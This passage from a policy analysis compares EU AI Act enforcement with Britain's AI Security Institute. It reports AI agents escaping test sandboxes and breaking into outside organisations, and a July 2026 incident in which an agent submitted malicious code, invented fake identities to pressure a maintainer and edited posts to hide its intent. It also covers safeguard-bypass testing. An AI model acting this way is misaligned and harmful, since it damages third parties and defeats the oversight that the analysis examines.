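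Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell a developer to meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer offers to fix a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. The Act calls all these demands requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

The procedural rules of July 2026 gave the Commission a faster way to act in urgent cases. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. These measures are the nearest European equivalent to the FRONTIER Act's emergency order. The American order would not require a breach of the law, but it would expire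 unless the Commerce Secretary extended it, whereas the European rules set no maximum length for interim measures.

A developer might challenge an interim order in court by arguing that the Commission gave itself too much power. The AI Act requires the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and an order that keeps a product off the market is arguably more than a procedure. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model, so the new rules change only the timing.

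As a final step, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of less than €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. *Article 101* allows the same maximum for breaking a safety duty, giving misleading information, denying access to a model or ignoring a demand for changes. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

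Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The developer can see the evidence, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read some of the confidential documents. It can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each new step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years.

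### The first investigations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the AI Act, according to a report linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

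The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen later said the questions covered how companies monitor the use of their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Office also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation based in the EU.

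On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission can already demand documents, test models and request changes without opening an investigation. It needs formal proceedings mainly to impose a fine, and they may take a long time. Christoph's closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At the same speed, a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved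 would be long out of date.

### Whether the Act covers research

The two companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover what happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release, as Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* shows. Both break-ins happened during testing, so several lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish the companies. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since researchers could hardly try out new ideas if each experiment needed the same paperwork as a finished product.

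People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's wording gives that view some support, because developers of models with systemic risk must assess dangers that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. That word would mean little if the exemption covered everything before release. The companies could answer that it refers to further work on a model already on the market.

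The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system's intended purpose. The Commission might also argue that this exclusion applies because the model reached Hugging Face's real servers, but a model that escapes from a laboratory test fits the definition poorly.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exemption protects researchers less than it appears to, because those who publish their models on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face may become liable under the Act. This helps the Commission only a little, because a researcher who publishes a model has chosen to make it available to others, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had not meant to let their agents out.

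The Commission's case therefore depends largely on which models were used in the tests. If a company was testing a model it already sold in Europe, it would be hard for the company to use the exemption for work before release. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would have a stronger case against weaknesses in the company's general safety procedures, which also protect the models it has on sale. Evidence of harm in Europe would help the Commission, because the Act covers systemic risks "at Union level".

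The break-ins came to light before 2 August 2026, so the companies could also argue that the Commission may not fine them for conduct that predates its power to impose fines. Neither difficulty would arise if a company gave a misleading answer to one of the later requests, because that would be a new offence unrelated to research.

Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If a court accepts the research defence, the rules will prove inadequate for agents that escape during tests. The EU could then amend the Act to cover dangerous models before release, much as the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal deployment.

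### Independence and technical capacity

The Office lacks the independence that American commissions had before *Slaughter*, because its political superiors, the European commissioners, make the final decisions. But commissioners are harder for one government to control than an American cabinet secretary is. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, and no national leader can dismiss them. The Commission's President can make a commissioner resign, and the European Parliament can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote.

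The same commissioner is responsible for both promoting and policing AI, a conflict the Atomic Energy Commission also had. In October 2025, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* announced an initiative to "speed up progress in very advanced AI", including competitions to develop frontier models in Europe. If a winner later broke the AI Act, Virkkunen's staff would have to investigate a company that her programme had supported.

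Political leaders can also push the Office to be stricter. In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for slowing down frontier AI development (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). A developer investigated after such a speech might suspect that politics played a part, even if the Office had good evidence.

Foreign pressure may matter more, since most frontier developers are American. In December 2025, the month the Commission fined X, the US government denied entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law. Commissioners who worry about tariffs or other retaliation have a reason to settle a case against OpenAI quietly. Binding commitments would let them do so without a fine. That could be a good result if the commitments were specific and the Office checked that OpenAI kept them.

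The Scientific Panel offers some protection from political pressure, because its members can issue alerts that the Commission did not request. But the Commission selects the members for renewable two-year terms and does not have to act on their alerts. It appointed 60 experts in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They held a special meeting in October on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

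The Office's main weakness is its limited technical capacity. The Next Web put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people, slightly fewer than Virkkunen's figure. If ten companies had models above the threshold, a unit of 40 could assign four people to each. The Federal Reserve's team for Silicon Valley Bank was about five times as large as one of those four-person teams. In a report that Christoph cites, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

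Outside experts can fill only part of the gap. Few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, but a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. Excluding most experts with such contracts would leave the Office with fewer testers, but accepting them readily would risk the conflicts of interest that private auditors face under the FRONTIER Act.

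### The example model in Europe

Both versions of the example model are above the threshold, so the Act would cover either one if the company planned to sell it in Europe. The company would have known from its training plans that the model would cross the threshold, so the Office should have learned of the model well before release. But the notification would not have included the model's ability to attack networks, which the company discovered only later.

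If the developer had signed the code of practice, the Office would probably first learn of that ability from the report due by release day. The test result would not count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition requires actual harm. Officials could find out sooner if they happened to ask about the developer's tests during the two months of internal deployment or the 30 days before release. The developer might reply that the research exemption still covered the model. That argument would be weaker if its staff had used the model to run a service for customers, because the Act's preamble suggests such use can count as putting a model on the market.

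If the Commission had enough warning, it could order interim measures to keep the model off the European market. It would need initial evidence that the company had broken the Act, for example by planning a release with safeguards that attackers could easily get around. The model's ability to attack networks would not in itself be a breach.

If the developer's turnover in the previous year was also $20 billion, the maximum fine would be 3 per cent of that, or $600 million, which is far more than €15 million and equal to about 11 days' revenue. The maximum would be only $300 million if turnover had doubled from $10 billion in the previous year. If the new model raised worldwide revenue by a fifth, the extra revenue would cover even the larger fine in less than two months, so the company might worry more about losing European customers than about the fine.

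A withdrawal would apply only in the EU. The developer could keep selling the model in the United States and using it on its own machines, and in either case the model could still reach computers in Europe.

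## Britain: existing regulators and a testing institute without enforcement powers

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and none of its regulators can withdraw a frontier model because it is dangerous. Regulators for finance, medicine and other fields apply their existing powers to AI, while the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models if the developers agree. This arrangement is close to what Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted in 2023, when she opposed a new American agency.

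### Rules for each use

A government white paper of March 2023 gave the existing regulators five principles to apply to AI, including safety and fairness, but no new powers. The medicines regulator oversees a company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals, and the financial regulators oversee a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications. The data protection regulator can act against either company if it misuses personal data. Its maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act sets a lower maximum percentage of turnover for fines relating to general-purpose models.

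In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use by existing regulators", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Ministers then asked the regulators for their plans. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) called economic growth a top priority and thanked regulators for their progress in promoting it. Breeden and Woods (2026) replied for the Bank of England and its banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, in *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*.

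### The AI Security Institute

The government opened the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers, much as CAISI answers to the Commerce Secretary. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of informing policy and supplying technical tools for regulation.

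The institute has much more money than CAISI. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026. That is more than ten times what Congress set aside for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, though the money may have to last several years. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff a year later. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting talented people despite paying less than private companies.

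By November 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). An earlier profile, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, describes 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 22 models. About one attempt in 30 worked, and at least one succeeded against every model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that pre-release tests have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, which developers could then fix.

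The AI Security Institute can publish a worrying result but cannot order better safeguards, restrict sales or impose a fine in response. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The institute has not asked for enforcement powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to develop voluntary standards with the companies.

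### When developers withhold a model

A voluntary test may come late or cover an unfinished model. In 2025 Google reportedly gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. The institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but a developer can change a model after handing over a snapshot.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would now review frontier models.

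Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an American official as saying this was "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but Jones and Stan name only Mythos 5.1.

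On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. Asked whether this would last, he said a country that relies on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

A law requiring a test before any sale in Britain might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic initially offered the model only to American organisations. Such a law would work better for a model its developer wanted to sell in Britain. But if the American government objected to the test, British customers might not get the model.

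### Bills that would change the arrangement

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It has governed since July 2024 but has not introduced a bill to impose it. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urges Prime Minister Andy Burnham to keep the promise.

Individual members of Parliament have proposed their own AI bills. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government opposed it but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Bills of this kind rarely pass without government support. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a bill for an AI Authority, and he argued again for legislation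 in his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026). The authority would mainly coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them, so creating it would not give the testing institute power to stop a release.

Ministers have extended the rules for particular uses of AI. In May 2026 an MP told the House of Commons that voluntary commitments through the institute were not enough. The minister pointed to existing rules and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a site that publishes parliamentary debates.

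Burnham may go further. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a compact in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His principles include independent verification of AI development, which would achieve little if a developer could refuse the verifier access.

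### The case for sector regulators

The best argument for relying on existing regulators, as Britain does, is that the harm a model can do depends on what people use it for. The same model might suggest a drug dose and rank job applicants. A wrong dose can kill a patient, whereas unfair ranking may be visible only when the records of thousands of applicants are examined together. A medicines regulator knows what evidence to demand about doses but little about employment law. A central AI regulator would have to hire experts in both fields or keep consulting the regulators that already have them.

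A new body could also duplicate work. If it had to approve a bank's lending model that the financial regulators already supervised, the bank would have to satisfy both, and their demands might conflict. The last argument is that a company could get lenient treatment for all its products by capturing a single AI regulator, whereas capturing the medicines regulator would not help it with the banking supervisor.

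The G20 has endorsed much of this reasoning. On 2 September 2026 its members unanimously adopted guidelines proposed by the United States. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) summarises them as advice to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU, a G20 member, still has its AI Office.

Some of the wording is milder than that summary. The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) recommends using existing sector rules "where appropriate", because sector regulators have expertise and enforcement tools. It also says new rules should "address gaps rather than duplicating existing protections". A government could therefore follow these passages and still regulate frontier models if it showed that existing regulators leave a gap.

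### The gap before a model has a use

There is such a gap. A model that a developer is still training, or using only on its own machines, is not yet being used to treat patients, approve loans or screen job applicants, so no sector regulator is responsible for it, even if it can already break into networks. By the time a bank or hospital adopts the model, criminals may have it too.

Ritchie gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown security flaws and led the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, to warn banks to prepare for a major attack. The Bank of England can make banks strengthen their defences, but those powers do not let it decide whether Anthropic releases such a model.

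Expertise is also scarce. If ten regulators each hired five specialists in frontier models, they would need 50 people, and each team would still be small. A central team can test a model once and share the results with all ten. It can also use secret information about weapons and foreign attackers, which the AI Security Institute pointed out in 2024 as an advantage of state testing. The worry about duplication is therefore a reason to centralise testing, even if sector regulators remain responsible for enforcement.

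The argument about capture is only partly convincing. Ministers are pressing every sector regulator to support growth, so dividing the work among them does not remove political pressure. But the institute has its own ties to the companies. It needs their goodwill to get access to their models, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, once worked at OpenAI. The government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a minister who wants those credits may hesitate to criticise the companies. A legal right of access would at least stop a developer from withholding its next model to punish the institute for a harsh report.

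### A central tester with sector enforcers

Britain already has a loose mixed design, in which a central institute tests models and sector regulators enforce the law. A minister told the Lords in January 2026 that the institute helps regulators get the information they need, according to Westminster Brief. A stronger version would require developers to submit their models and require the institute to share urgent results within days.

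If the institute found that a model used by many banks would follow malicious instructions hidden in a customer's email, it would tell the Bank of England. The Bank could require banks to keep the model away from payment systems until the developer fixed the fault. The medicines regulator could check whether medical products built on the same model had the same weakness, without repeating the original test.

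A sector regulator could sometimes impose requirements on the developer too. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which lets the financial regulators set rules for the services it provides to financial firms. If the Treasury designated an AI developer, the regulators could require it to fix a dangerous fault in the model it supplies to banks, but they could not use that power to stop sales to the general public.

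The design therefore still needs someone with the power to hold back a model that is dangerous whatever people use it for. Parliament could give that power to a minister, who would have to publish reasons and defend the decision in court. The institute would supply the evidence but not make the decision, so its testers would have less reason to fit their findings to the minister's wishes.

### The July 2026 test

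A tester with guaranteed access would hold powerful models with their safeguards removed, so someone would need to oversee the tester too. In July 2026 the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them and find a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

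In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

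The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when the institute's general security system flagged unusual data leaving its network. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The institute had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Staff had also worded some tasks wrongly, which led the agent to treat them as impossible within the rules.

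Clearer instructions might not have been enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, so a tester has to contain an agent without relying on its judgement.

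The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most testing about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If British law had required one of the paused tests before every release, new models would have had to wait through August and September or go on sale without the test. A law that makes testing compulsory should therefore name a second laboratory that can take over.

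The institute published its report within a week of discovering the problem and planned an outside review by METR. But it had decided for itself how much risk to take, and it led the investigation into its own mistake. An agency that hid such an accident to protect its reputation would be acting as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it withheld its advisers' report on the Detroit reactor.

Parliament could reduce that risk by having an outside security body approve any test that combines internet access with disabled safeguards. A separate investigator could examine accidents, as Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch does for aircraft, and publish the findings without the tester's permission. Anyone harmed by a test should also be able to claim compensation from the government, because they never agreed to take part.

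### The example model in Britain

Britain has no compute threshold for testing, so the institute could examine either version of the example model, but only if the developer agreed. The developer would not have to tell the institute about the two months of internal deployment. If the developer offered the model for testing 30 days before release, the institute would probably confirm that the model can attack networks, since the institute regularly tests for that ability. It could suggest better safeguards and warn ministers, the National Cyber Security Centre and the sector regulators, but it could not postpone the release.

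The warning would still be useful, because banks and hospitals could repair their most exposed systems before the model went on sale. If the developer refused the test, or the White House asked it to wait, the banks and hospitals might get no warning.

Suppose a criminal then used the model to steal a hospital's patient records. The police could pursue the criminal, and the data protection regulator could investigate whether the hospital had protected the records properly. But the regulator would have no obvious case against the developer, which had never held the records.
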